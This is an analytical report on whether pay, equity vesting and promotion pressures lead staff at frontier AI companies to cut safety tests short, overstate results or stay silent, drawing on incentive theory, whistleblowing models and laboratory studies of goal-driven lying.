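# Career incentives and unethical conduct by employees at AI developers

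## What the claim says, and how AI company staff are paid and promoted

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Their employees make many decisions that matter to people outside the company, such as how long to test a model before release, what to tell the public about its faults, and when to take a worry to a manager. These employees also want raises, promotions and secure jobs, and many hold shares that gain value when the company does well. A company that releases a strong model ahead of its rivals wins customers and investment, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company. This is why some people suspect that career incentives lead some staff to do things they shouldn't.

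Put in one sentence, the claim is that the pull of promotion, pay and job security causes some people at frontier AI companies to act against the public interest. This is a causal claim, and it holds only if three things are true:

1. An incentive exists: the employee stands to gain by one course of action, or to lose by another.
2. The incentive changes what the employee does.
3. The change harms the public, or at least exposes it to more danger.

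Suppose an engineer signs off a safety test after one week, though the plan called for four. She holds shares worth several million dollars and will lose them if she leaves before next year. These facts don't establish that she had an incentive to cut the test short, that the incentive swayed her, or that harm resulted. If nobody would have held the full four weeks against her, she had no incentive to stop early. She might have signed anyway, because she thought the last three weeks redundant or because she is careless. Or the money might have swayed her, but a colleague caught the fault before release. It's easy to prove one of these three points and assume the other two. Figures on pay, however large, bear only on whether an incentive exists.

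The claim is true if even a few people in key positions would have acted differently without the financial incentive, and the public is worse off because they didn't. Money needn't be the only cause of their conduct, or influence everyone.

### What counts as unethical conduct

In this report, conduct is unethical if an employee, by acting or staying silent, breaks a law, a published commitment or a duty of honesty, or exposes the public to a risk the employee believes is unjustified.

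Cutting a safety test short usually counts as unethical conduct. If the company has publicly promised to run the test before release, stopping early breaks that commitment, whatever the engineer thinks of the test. If there is no such promise, stopping early is still unethical when she expects the remaining weeks to reveal a serious problem, because she is exposing the public to a risk she thinks is unjustified. It isn't unethical if she honestly believes the test duplicates another, even if she turns out to be wrong.

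Overstating a result is a simpler case. A researcher might run an evaluation ten times and report the best run as if it were typical. This is unethical conduct even if nobody is harmed, because it breaks a duty of honesty, which an arithmetic mistake does not.

An employee's silence counts as unethical conduct if she knows that a model gives usable help with a dangerous task and that the people deciding on its release are unaware of this. The case is harder if she told her manager and the manager did nothing. Reasonable people disagree about whether she then owes a warning to the board, a regulator or the press.

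An engineer who works on a companion chatbot he finds tacky is not acting unethically if he breaks no law or promise, deceives nobody, and doesn't think the product dangerous. Employers pay people to do work they might not otherwise choose. If doing disliked work for money counted as unethical, the claim would be true of nearly every job, and we would learn nothing about AI companies from it. The case is different if he dislikes the chatbot because he thinks it will hurt lonely teenagers and that the harm is unjustified, since his objection is then no longer just a matter of taste.

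One weakness of the definition is that its last clause depends on what the employee believes, which pay may change. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours warned that financial and social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about risk. Some of the people it consulted worried about staff who change their minds because of the people around them, for reasons they wouldn't endorse on reflection. An employee who has talked herself into thinking a risk is acceptable doesn't violate the last clause, though she may be the person the critics have in mind. The clauses on law, commitments and honesty don't have this problem, so breaches of them are better evidence.

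The word "unjustified" also matters. Many people who build these systems think they are dangerous. Some of them also think everyone is safer with a careful company at the front of the field than with a careless one, so they consider their own work justified. They are not acting unethically by this definition. Others, as 80,000 Hours noted, think nobody should speed up AI progress until there is a plan to make it safe. Someone who holds that view but stays, for the money, in a job that speeds up AI progress does meet the definition.

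### Salary and shares

Base salaries are high. Anthropic was offering $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers in autumn 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. The range comes from the company's own job listing, but it doesn't show what any particular engineer earns. Crowdsourced sites such as Levels.fyi, where staff enter their own pay, provide some data for other companies. Much of this data is unverified, and the sites' totals depend on the price they assume for shares that don't trade on any market.

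Employees' shares are worth far more than their salaries, and usually come as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which is worth a lot if the share price has risen since. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share later if the employee meets certain conditions, mainly staying at the company.

The best recent figures on staff equity come from Anthropic, which had to publish them to list on the stock market. Trading began on 19 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) used the final prospectus, the document a company must give investors, to report that staff held options over about 1.77 billion shares and about 1.03 billion restricted units, together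 worth $232.5 billion at the offer price. The company had roughly 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the average is about $43.9 million per employee.

Those counts are official, but the average is only a calculation. It's a poor guide to what a typical employee has, because Anthropic disclosed totals and not individual holdings. Staff must also pay to exercise their options, though at an average of $2.91 a share this would reduce the total by only about $5.2 billion, before tax.

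There are only estimates of how the wealth is distributed, and they differ. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cited a model-based estimate that nearly every employee had become a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, cited a report of at least 400 in that top group. Even if all these numbers were halved, the stakes would still be unusually large for salaried staff.

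Whether wealth gives an employee a reason to behave badly depends on how they could lose it. An employee due to receive $40 million over the next three years would lose most of it by resigning, whereas one who already has the money would keep it. Vesting, the schedule by which an employee comes to own granted shares, therefore matters more than the headline sums. American technology companies commonly spread it over four years. EconoTimes noted that none of the restricted units in Anthropic's count had met their service condition when the shares began trading. At $83 each, those units were worth about $85 billion, well over a third of the whole pool, and that money depended on people continuing to work there.

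Employees often have to stay for a minimum period before any of their equity vests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, said the minimum there was six months. Coxon had been there for four months, and told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, an interview for the news site Axios, "I left before any of my equity vested." The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped its six-month wait for new hires.

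Pay at these companies often rewards staying, at least for the first few years, and some people find that they don't leave as soon as they think they should. 80,000 Hours called this "golden handcuffs". Coxon's case shows that some people leave anyway, but it is a weak test of how strongly pay discourages leaving. Somebody four months into a job has less to forfeit than somebody with two years of grants pending, and Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a previous employer.

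### Turning shares into money

Until a company lists, staff can usually sell their shares only when it lets them, often through a tender offer, in which investors buy some of the employees' shares. News outlets reported that current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Some Anthropic employees also sold shares privately before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Because staff usually need the company's consent to sell, a private company has a hold over them even after their shares vest. The best-known use of equity as leverage is OpenAI's exit agreements, which until 2024 put financial pressure on departing staff not to criticise the company.

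A listing loosens that hold gradually. According to Fore, Anthropic's staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and become eligible to sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) put the first-day allowance at up to 315 million shares, spread across non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, with further releases over the following year. During that year, a large part of the staff's wealth depends on the price of shares they can't yet sell.

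The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Cameron, and at $88.30 on the second, according to MarketWatch. Across all the options and units, that drop is a paper loss of about $25 billion in one day, or some $4.7 million per employee on the same crude average as before.

If large shareholdings do distort employees' conduct, they seem more likely to do so by discouraging public warnings than by changing how hard people work. One engineer's extra effort hardly affects the value of a trillion-dollar company, so owning shares probably gives them little reason to work much harder. But a single employee can publicly warn that a flagship model is unsafe, and investors might well react.

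The other companies are at different stages of going public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). It said then that it had made no final decision on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By October the expected date had slipped to 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. SpaceX, which now owns xAI according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, listed in June 2026. Google and Meta have traded publicly for many years, so their staff can generally sell shares soon after they vest. Both earn most of their money from advertising, so the value of an AI researcher's shares there depends less on the next model.

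### Reviews, promotion and dismissal

Companies disclose far less about who gets promoted than about who owns shares. At Google and Meta, whose systems are the most familiar, managers regularly rate each employee against the company's expectations for their level, then meet to compare ratings across teams. The rating affects the employee's bonus, next share grant and case for promotion. Employees talk about needing to show "impact", which in practice tends to mean a launch, a metric that went up, or a tool that other teams adopted. It is hard to show impact by preventing an accident. Economists have formally modeled what happens when an employer can measure one task but not another.

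Employees can lose their jobs over low ratings. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that the company would cut about 5% of its workforce, choosing the lowest performers.

Many researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic share the title "member of technical staff", so getting ahead there probably has less to do with titles than with leading a larger project, getting more computing power or receiving more shares. Outsiders mostly don't know how much weight any of these companies gives to careful safety work when rating employees. This is a serious gap because the claim requires an incentive that favours the wrong act over the right one. Generous pay alone doesn't create that incentive, since a company could pay its staff millions and promote the ones who delay unsafe releases.

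Most of these employees work in the United States under at-will employment, which means either side may end the job at any time without notice or explanation. Employers still can't dismiss someone for a reason the law forbids, such as race or, in many circumstances, reporting a crime. Montana is the only state that generally departs from the at-will rule. An employee who annoys a manager by objecting to a lawful but risky release therefore has little legal protection, and dismissal ordinarily stops both salary and vesting. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law requires an employer to have a fair reason to dismiss someone who has completed a qualifying period.

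### What makes this workforce unusual

Bankers and pharmaceutical researchers also hold shares and fear for their jobs. Staff at frontier AI companies differ from them in a few ways, most of which could make unethical conduct either more or less likely.

Anthropic told investors that competition for qualified staff was "exceptionally intense", in a passage quoted by Fore. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) cited reported packages of up to $10 million for experienced researchers. A year later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that such terms went to only a few senior people and weren't simple signing bonuses. Still, a researcher with several offers has little reason to fear dismissal and is freer to object to unethical conduct.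 But offers like these go to people with visible achievements, and a rival frontier company will pay them in its own shares, so those who change employers usually still have a stake in the AI race.

Some staff need their job to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American permit for skilled foreign staff, depends on an employer's sponsorship and generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A pending application for permanent residence may also depend on that employer. A star researcher will find a new sponsor within days, but a junior engineer with a family and a bad reference may not. The threat of dismissal could influence that engineer more than company shares do.

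Anthropic's staff also have some formal power. By law, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect a majority of the board, and the company intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". The company also planned a special class of stock that would give employees votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that reading is right, the people with the most to gain from a high share price can overrule trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in it.

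Many people also join these companies because they think AI could be catastrophic and want to reduce that risk. 80,000 Hours has suggested some of the jobs to its readers for that reason, pointing out that safety researchers there get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than they would elsewhere. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic to do much the same work. Lazzaro took this as a sign that a reputation for safety had become a way to recruit. People who choose an employer for this reason should be harder than most to sway with money.

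Anthropic's leaders don't seem to take this for granted. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons, according to Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop*. Interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI business for safety's sake and the stock went to zero. IT之家's *Anthropic面试流程曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Axios report, added that every candidate has a culture interview and that the company doesn't negotiate pay. One candidate, posting anonymously, recalled admitting that worthless stock would make them unhappy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. It's hard to know what such a question can detect, since the answer isn't difficult to rehearse and some applicants pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, as Fore reported. The seven founders have made a costlier commitment, at least on paper,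 by pledging to give away 80% of their stakes.

A sense of mission can also lead employees to act unethically. Those who believe their company is the responsible one may think it has to win, and that this justifies shortening a test. Coxon told Mills of never having seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, the kind that helps justify pressing on. An employee who thinks this way might shorten the test even without owning any shares.

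## What incentive theory predicts, and the rival explanations

Ambition and a sense of mission can both lead an engineer to cut a safety test short, so we can't infer her motive from the shortened test alone. Economists have worked out in some detail how people motivated by pay and promotion behave, which makes it easier to see where the other explanations' predictions differ.

### Two tasks and one supply of effort

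Most of the theory starts from the multitask problem, in which an employer rewards one task and can't easily measure another, so employees shift their effort to the rewarded one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the problem its standard mathematical form. The paper modeled how an employee divides her time among tasks, whereas most earlier models covered only how to make her work harder at one. One of its examples was a plan to pay schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the exams didn't cover.

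Take an engineer who spends t₁ hours on release work and t₂ hours on safety testing. Each extra hour costs her more than the one before, because she is more tired, but an hour is equally tiring whichever task she spends it on. Her cost therefore depends only on the total, and we can write it as C(t₁ + t₂). Her employer pays a fixed salary, plus α₁ for each hour's worth of release work and α₂ for each hour's worth of testing. Leaving the salary aside, she gains

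α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

Suppose an employee earns $100 for each hour of release work (α₁) and $60 for each hour of testing (α₂). If she moves an hour from testing to release work, she is just as tired and $40 richer. The same is true of every hour of testing, so she moves them all. She then adds hours of release work until the $100 for another hour would no longer make up for the extra tiredness. She will divide her time between the tasks only if the two rates are equal. A higher reward for release work is enough to cause this shift, even if she doesn't dislike testing and nobody cuts the reward for it.

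All effort moves away from testing because the model assumes the tasks are perfect substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a more general version, in which time spent on one task makes the other somewhat harder and only part of the effort moves. Tasks can also help each other, as when an engineer who has just tested an AI model finds it easier to fix. Rewarding one task then encourages both.

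The problem with setting the two rates equal is that testing is hard to measure. Everyone can see whether a launch happened, but a clean test report may come from a safe model, a lazy tester or good luck. Tying pay to such a noisy measure makes it depend partly on chance, and an employee who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept that. In the model, this extra pay is ½rα²σ², where r is her dislike of risk, α the reward rate and σ² the noise in the measure. The noisier the measure, the weaker the best reward for testing. If nobody can measure testing at all, the best reward for it is zero, and any reward for release work then draws all her effort away from testing.

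The employer may then do best to pay no bonus for either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to a point without a bonus. An engineer on a flat salary will put in a reasonable week and, since neither task pays more, has no reason to refuse the split her manager asks for. In their proof, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, a flat fee is better than any fee that varies with measured performance, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This holds only if the worker is indifferent between the tasks, so an engineer who finds testing dull may neglect it even on a flat salary.

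Another solution is to give the tasks to different people. In the model, the employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job, with strong rewards, and the hardest to measure in another, with weak ones. This holds even if the two workers are identical. An AI company following this advice would have testers whose pay and promotion didn't depend on launches. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work, since a production worker can always work faster by taking less care. An engineer writing training code can do the same, and the many small choices about how careful to be can't be handed to a separate team.

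Employers can also use rules. In the model, the harder it is to measure the work that matters, the stronger the case for forbidding whatever competes with it. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) defended bureaucratic rules on these grounds, as a substitute for bonuses that would do damage. A fixed testing period before every release is such a rule, because it takes the decision about when to stop testing away from the engineer who would gain by stopping early.

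The lecture also covers cheating. If an employer has a single measure of performance, and an employee can raise it either by doing the job or by manipulating the figures, a stronger reward produces more of both. Holmström's example was Atlanta's public school system, where an investigation into the 2009 tests found cheating at 44 of 56 schools and held 178 teachers and principals responsible for correcting pupils' answers. A researcher who reports only the best of ten evaluation runs is manipulating the figures in much the same way. Psychologists and economists have looked for this kind of behaviour in laboratory experiments.

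### An invented example

Suppose an engineer has one spare week before a launch and can spend it on release work or on testing. A promotion would be worth $300,000 to her. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Week of release work | Week of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in her chance of promotion | 4 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Value to her | $12,000 | $3,000 |
| Fall in the chance of a failure that costs the public $100 million | None | 0.5 percentage points |
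| Value to the public | $0 | $500,000 |

She does better by $9,000 if she works on the release, and the public does better by $500,000 if she tests.

Owning $2 million in company shares would do little to align her interests with the public's if the failure cut their value by 1%. She would lose $20,000, and a week of testing makes that loss 0.5 percentage points less likely, so the shares add only $100 to the value of testing to her. Testing would become the better choice for her only if the failure wiped out more than 90% of her stake. If the price fell by only 1%, she would need more than $180 million in shares. Equity gives an employee a reason to protect the other shareholders, but nearly all of the $100 million loss falls on people who own no shares.

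A little concern for other people would change the engineer's decision. If she values preventing a dollar of public harm at just two cents of her own money, testing is worth another $10,000 to her, and she tests. Many people at these companies surely care more than that. We can use the theory to predict the direction of the incentive, but we need evidence about conduct to know how often people act on it.

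The result also depends on the 0.5-point figure, and nobody knows how much one more week of testing reduces the chance of a rare disaster. An engineer who puts the reduction at 0.005 points would value the public benefit at $5,000 and could choose release work with a clear conscience. She might be wrong, and her chance of promotion might have made the lower figure easier to believe.

### Reputation and promotion contests

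Many of the rewards ambitious employees work for aren't in their contracts, including a good reputation, bigger projects and offers from other companies. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models these career concerns. In the model, nobody knows how talented an employee is, including the employee herself. Her output is the sum of her talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, which they use to revise their opinion of her talent and set her next wage. She therefore works hard to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so they don't overestimate her, but if she worked less hard, they would underestimate her.

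Effort is usually highest early in a career, when each new result changes opinions most. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in the original paper's mathematics without changing the results qualitatively. At an AI company, other employers can see launches and published papers but not the accidents that careful testing prevented. If career concerns matter there, new hires and people planning to move should feel the strongest pull towards visible results.

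The same paper gives a reason to expect the opposite. When a manager proposes an investment, people judge her ability by whether it succeeds, so a manager who dislikes risk may prefer to propose nothing. In one version, where managers can't prove how promising a project looked beforehand, even those who don't mind risk become too cautious, and the only stable outcome is that nobody invests. An executive whose name is on a launch might delay it for similar reasons. Career concerns should therefore make people cautious when others will notice a failure, and hasty when others will notice only a delay. Holmstrom's risk-averse manager also prefers projects that could fail for reasons outside her control. If that carries over to AI companies, staff will take more risks with a launch when several teams would share the blame for a failure.

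Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, treated promotion as a contest between two workers in which the one with the higher output gets the larger prize, regardless of the margin. Each works until the cost of a little more effort equals the gap between the prizes multiplied by the extra chance of winning that effort brings. The $12,000 in the invented example comes from this calculation. Average pay affects whether people enter the contest, but the gap determines how hard they compete. When the gap widens, evenly matched contestants all work harder, and each has the same chance of winning as before.

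Lazear and Rosen used tournament theory to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day he is promoted to president, even though his skills have not changed. The president's large salary motivates everyone who might later win the job. It follows that a company could make all its engineers rich and still give them little reason to cut corners, if promotion brought little extra. A company with modest pay and one very desirable promotion could put them under much more pressure to do so.

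Contests can also discourage people from helping each other. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that narrower pay gaps can be efficient for this reason. An engineer who spends a week finding faults in a colleague's model may be helping a competitor. But only relative performance counts in a contest, so a testing rule that binds everyone needn't harm anyone's chances. An engineer who would fall behind if she alone tested thoroughly should be much more willing to do it if all her competitors must too.

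### When an employee speaks up

Employees can also act unethically by staying silent. A simple rule for when someone speaks up is

M + E > p × L.

Here M is the value she places on doing the right thing, whatever the outcome. E is the good she expects to do, which is the chance that somebody acts on her warning multiplied by the value to her of the result. The chance of retaliation is p, and L is what she would lose. Suppose an engineer has $4 million in unvested shares and sees a 25% chance that speaking up will get her dismissed. Her expected loss is $1 million, so she speaks only if M and E together are worth more than that to her. Few people assign a dollar value to their conscience, but the rule helps show what different remedies would change.

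| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Anonymous reporting | Lowers p |
| A ban on retaliation | Lowers p if employers expect enforcement; compensation also lowers L |
| Faster vesting, or letting leavers keep and sell their shares | Lowers L |
| A cash reward for whistleblowers | Offsets the expected loss, p × L |
| An outside body with the power to investigate | Raises E |
| A clear duty to report, in law or a professional code | Raises M, since silence is now plainly a breach |

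The best remedy depends on which term is keeping people silent. If an engineer is sure that nobody will act, protecting her job leaves E at zero, and she will speak only if her conscience outweighs whatever risk remains. Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, similarly concluded that regulators' response to tip-offs and the severity of their punishments should depend on what motivates whistle-blowers.

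There is some evidence that every term matters. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and money played some part in 27% of cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Many had to overcome fear of retaliation, or doubts that anyone would act on what they reported.

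These percentages don't measure how employees in general behave, because everyone in the sample spoke up and most became well known for it. People with strong consciences would be common in such a group even if most employees stayed silent out of fear. The retaliation figure is also a poor guide to the risk of raising a worry with one's manager, since complaints that managers quietly resolve are unlikely to appear in a list of famous cases.

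Financial and moral motives can lead employees to report misconduct in different ways. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, an employee may act out of concern for social welfare or for the satisfaction of doing the right thing. Regulators usually need stronger evidence than a company's own compliance department does. An employee who worries about the harm done while she gathers that evidence may therefore report internally first, even if a reward is available for reporting externally.

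The simple rule treats the chance of retaliation and the chance of success as separate. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) connects them in a model of Britain's National Health Service. In the model, someone who reports a problem gains if managers uphold the report and is punished if they dismiss it, so a higher chance of success also means a lower chance of retaliation. Success depends heavily on whether colleagues back the report. Backing it means giving evidence, which exposes their own conduct to scrutiny, while those who keep quiet may win the managers' approval if the report fails. Colleagues may therefore stay silent even when they believe the report.

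In this model, protecting the person who reports can produce more reports without making managers uphold a larger share of them. Ercole suggests an amnesty for colleagues who testify, like the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members who confess. The model is theoretical and concerns hospitals, but AI companies could easily have the same problem. An engineer who confirms that a release was unsafe may have to explain why she approved it. The model also predicts that managers who expect to move on soon will dismiss more reports, because the consequences are likely to arrive after they have left.

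### Other explanations for the same conduct

A company could pay everyone a flat salary, promote by seniority and still release unsafe models. At least six explanations for this don't depend on an employee's pay or promotion, and each predicts something that the incentive account does not.

One rival explanation is that employees sincerely think the world is safer if their company leads. If so, they should behave the same way whatever they stand to gain. An engineer who has sold all her shares should be as willing to shorten a safety test as one with three years of vesting ahead. Incentive theory predicts that behaviour will depend on what people stand to gain, so they should become more outspoken once their shares have vested. Believers should also be willing to lose money for the mission, for instance by supporting a slowdown that applied to every company and cut the value of their own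 shares. The two explanations are hardest to separate when pay has influenced the belief, so an employee's views before the job offer are better evidence than her views after several years of vesting.

**Competition between companies.** If people rush because they fear falling behind, tests should get shorter when a rival is about to launch, whether or not performance reviews are near. Staff with nothing personal to gain should rush too. Changing the bonus scheme would achieve little, but an agreement that slowed every company would relieve the pressure even if pay stayed the same.

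Competition for workers can also discourage ethical conduct through pay. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2015) models workers who each have a measurable task and an "ethical" one that no contract can reward. Companies competing for talented people offer larger bonuses for measured work, partly because less productive workers find such contracts less attractive. As bonuses rise, workers shift effort away from the ethical task. Some competition is still useful, because an employer with no rivals makes the rewards for less productive workers too weak, so welfare is highest at an intermediate level of competition. In the simplest version of the model, a cap on bonuses could solve the problem, but it can backfire if companies switch to more wasteful rewards. The bidding war for AI researchers looks somewhat similar, though much of their pay is equity rather than a bonus for individual output.

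One rival explanation is diffused responsibility. When a dozen people must approve a release, each may assume that somebody else has checked the risks carefully. Adding reviewers could then make the checking worse, and naming one person as responsible should improve it even if nobody's pay changes. Failures would also occur where nobody stood to gain from them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving each task to one person, but for a different reason. In their model, sharing a task makes two people's pay depend on the same luck, and the employer has to compensate both for that risk. So if checking improves after a company names one person, that is weak evidence for either explanation unless we also know how the company pays people.

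Uncertainty about what is right could also explain some decisions that look unethical. Experts disagree about how dangerous current models are and which tests are useful, so honest people will sometimes misjudge a model and release it too early. If uncertainty is the cause, they should also hold back safe models by mistake, unless the evidence is misleading in one direction. Outsiders with nothing at stake should disagree about the same decisions, and better evidence should change people's minds. If incentives are the cause, the mistakes should lean towards release, most of all among those who gain from it.

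**Selection.** A company's staff may be relaxed about risk because worried people turned down the job or resigned, even if no individual changed. Selection predicts that new employees will already hold the company's typical views on their first day, and that those who later leave differed from their colleagues from the start. If pay changes people, the same person should become less worried, or at least quieter, as their financial stake grows. A single survey can't distinguish the two explanations, because both produce a staff that is richer and less worried than outsiders. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave. Pay may also affect selection, if large offers attract people who care more about money.

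**Orders from above.** Sometimes employees cut a test short because an executive told them to. Their conduct should then change when the executive or the instruction changes, even if pay doesn't, and the executives' incentives matter more than the engineers'. An explicit order may not be necessary. Holmström observed in his Nobel lecture that employees want to know what the boss wants so that they can make a good impression, and that changing only the accounting system can greatly affect behaviour. If a chief executive asks about the launch date at every meeting and never about the tests, staff will infer that the date matters more. Employees who comply because they fear dismissal are still responding to an incentive. Comparing them with colleagues who have plenty of savings and several job offers would help show how much that fear matters.

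These explanations can all be true at once, even of the same person. An engineer might join because she believes in the mission, hurry because a rival is about to launch, and keep quiet about a failed test because her shares vest in March. The claim about career incentives is true of her if she would have spoken up had her shares already vested.

### Can responsible employees make up an irresponsible company?

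Some critics of AI companies argue that a company can act recklessly even if every employee is a decent person who would prefer it to be careful. They point out that a company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going slowly carries a 30% chance of bankruptcy, while racing ahead carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy and another 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the company along with much of the world. Racing is financially better for the company, because it is ruined 20% of the time instead of 30%, but it is far worse for almost everyone else.

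Several things may keep employees from stopping an unethical project. Managers may hire people who don't make trouble, perhaps believing that they are only looking for a good "culture fit". They may tell only a few people about the most worrying results. An engineer who refuses to take part may lose her job and delay the project by only the few weeks it takes to replace her. If all the engineers refused together they could stop the project, but each has reason to fear being the only one to refuse. This can all happen without anyone planning it, because companies that happen to work this way may grow faster, and other companies may copy them.

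One reply is that the argument makes ordinary behavior look sinister. In most companies, people care about their pay, colleagues and families, and have no firm view about where the business is heading. A company that doubles in size every year will struggle to keep a shared outlook, and many of its staff will bring habits from previous employers. On this view, the silence about catastrophic risk needs no special explanation. The reply seems right about how silence can arise, but employees who regard their work as just a job will still do little to resist a reckless decision.

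Another reply is that staff may have good reasons to support a risky decision. If their company goes bankrupt, a less careful one may take its place, while a successful company can pay for safety research and argue for better laws. This could well be true of a particular company. But employees at several rival companies seem to believe it of their own, and only one company can be the most responsible.

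Employees may also have more power than the argument implies. Top AI researchers are hard to replace, and several leaving together could hurt a company badly. Even one refusal delays the company and probably leaves it with a less skilled replacement. Junior staff and people on work visas have much less power.

A more serious objection is that the argument can be very hard to disprove. If investigators find no policy of rejecting worried applicants, a critic can say that the filter is informal. If they find no informal filter, the critic can say that worried people never applied. Both are plausible, but the critic should say what evidence would count against them. If interviewers screen out worried people, applicants who raise safety concerns should receive fewer offers than equally skilled applicants who don't. If worried people stay away by choice, they should be underrepresented among applicants,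 and interviewers should treat those who do apply the same as other applicants.

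## Experiments on pay, targets and dishonesty

Small laboratory experiments can test whether a pay scheme affects how often people lie. Researchers randomly assign participants to different schemes, give everyone a chance to lie, and compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in lying probably comes from the scheme and not from the sort of people who would have chosen it. AI companies are unlikely to let researchers run a similar experiment on their engineers, such as counting how many cut a safety test short under each scheme.

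### Missing a target by one

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, asked 154 undergraduates to make words from a set of seven letters in each of seven one-minute rounds. They told some students to do their best. They gave others a difficult goal of nine words a round, and paid some of those students $2 each time they met it. Afterwards the students checked their own words against a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine. The students thought the reports were untraceable, but an extra round with different letters for each person let the researchers match reports to workbooks.

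| Instructions | Students who overstated at least once | Rounds with exactly eight valid words in which students claimed nine or more |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 15% |
| Nine-word goal, no extra pay | 22.7% | 34% |
| Nine-word goal, $2 each time | 30.2% | 48% |

Students with a goal lied more than students without one, especially when they had only just missed it. Carelessness doesn't explain this well, because careless students would also fail to claim some of their successes. Students without a goal overclaimed and underclaimed about equally often, while those with a goal erred mostly in their own favour.

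The students with an unpaid goal had nothing to gain from lying except the satisfaction of having met it. They still overstated their results more than those told to do their best, although the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. Paying students for meeting the goal raised lying slightly further, but not significantly, and with about 50 students in each of those groups, only a large difference would have been detected. So a company that scrapped its launch bonuses but kept its launch targets might still leave employees tempted to lie.

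Even the paid students hardly ever stole outright. They paid themselves from an envelope in private, and only one took money, a single dollar, for a round he or she admitted missing. Those who cheated seem to have needed a false claim to justify taking the money. Similarly, an employee who would never take money from her employer's safe might round up a test result that her bonus depends on.

Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) compared a target bonus with two other kinds of performance pay, a fixed sum per word and a contest. Participants were about equally productive under all three, but exaggerated most when they had a target. In EHS Today's *Study*, a trade-press report on the experiment, Song speculated that people feel much worse about missing a target narrowly than about missing it by a lot. If AI staff are similar, results that only just pass are the ones to double-check. For example, if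 a model must refuse 95% of dangerous requests before release and it refuses 94%, an engineer could drop a few "ambiguous" requests from the test to make it pass and barely feel she had lied.

### Bonuses and contests

An engineer can earn a target bonus by her own efforts, but much of what she gains or loses on her shares is luck. *Cheating in the workplace* (Gill, Prowse and Vlassopoulos, 2013) studied luck-based pay by recruiting people online for a task and exposing some of them to random bonuses. Workers exposed to the random bonuses cheated more than the others but got no more done. More productive workers were also more dishonest, which is worrying if productive people are the ones who get promoted.

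One explanation is that people cheat when their pay seems unfair, and a lottery can seem unfair. If so, the result may not apply to engineers who think their share grants are generous. It would apply better to two colleagues who do the same work, but one is now far richer because they joined a year apart.

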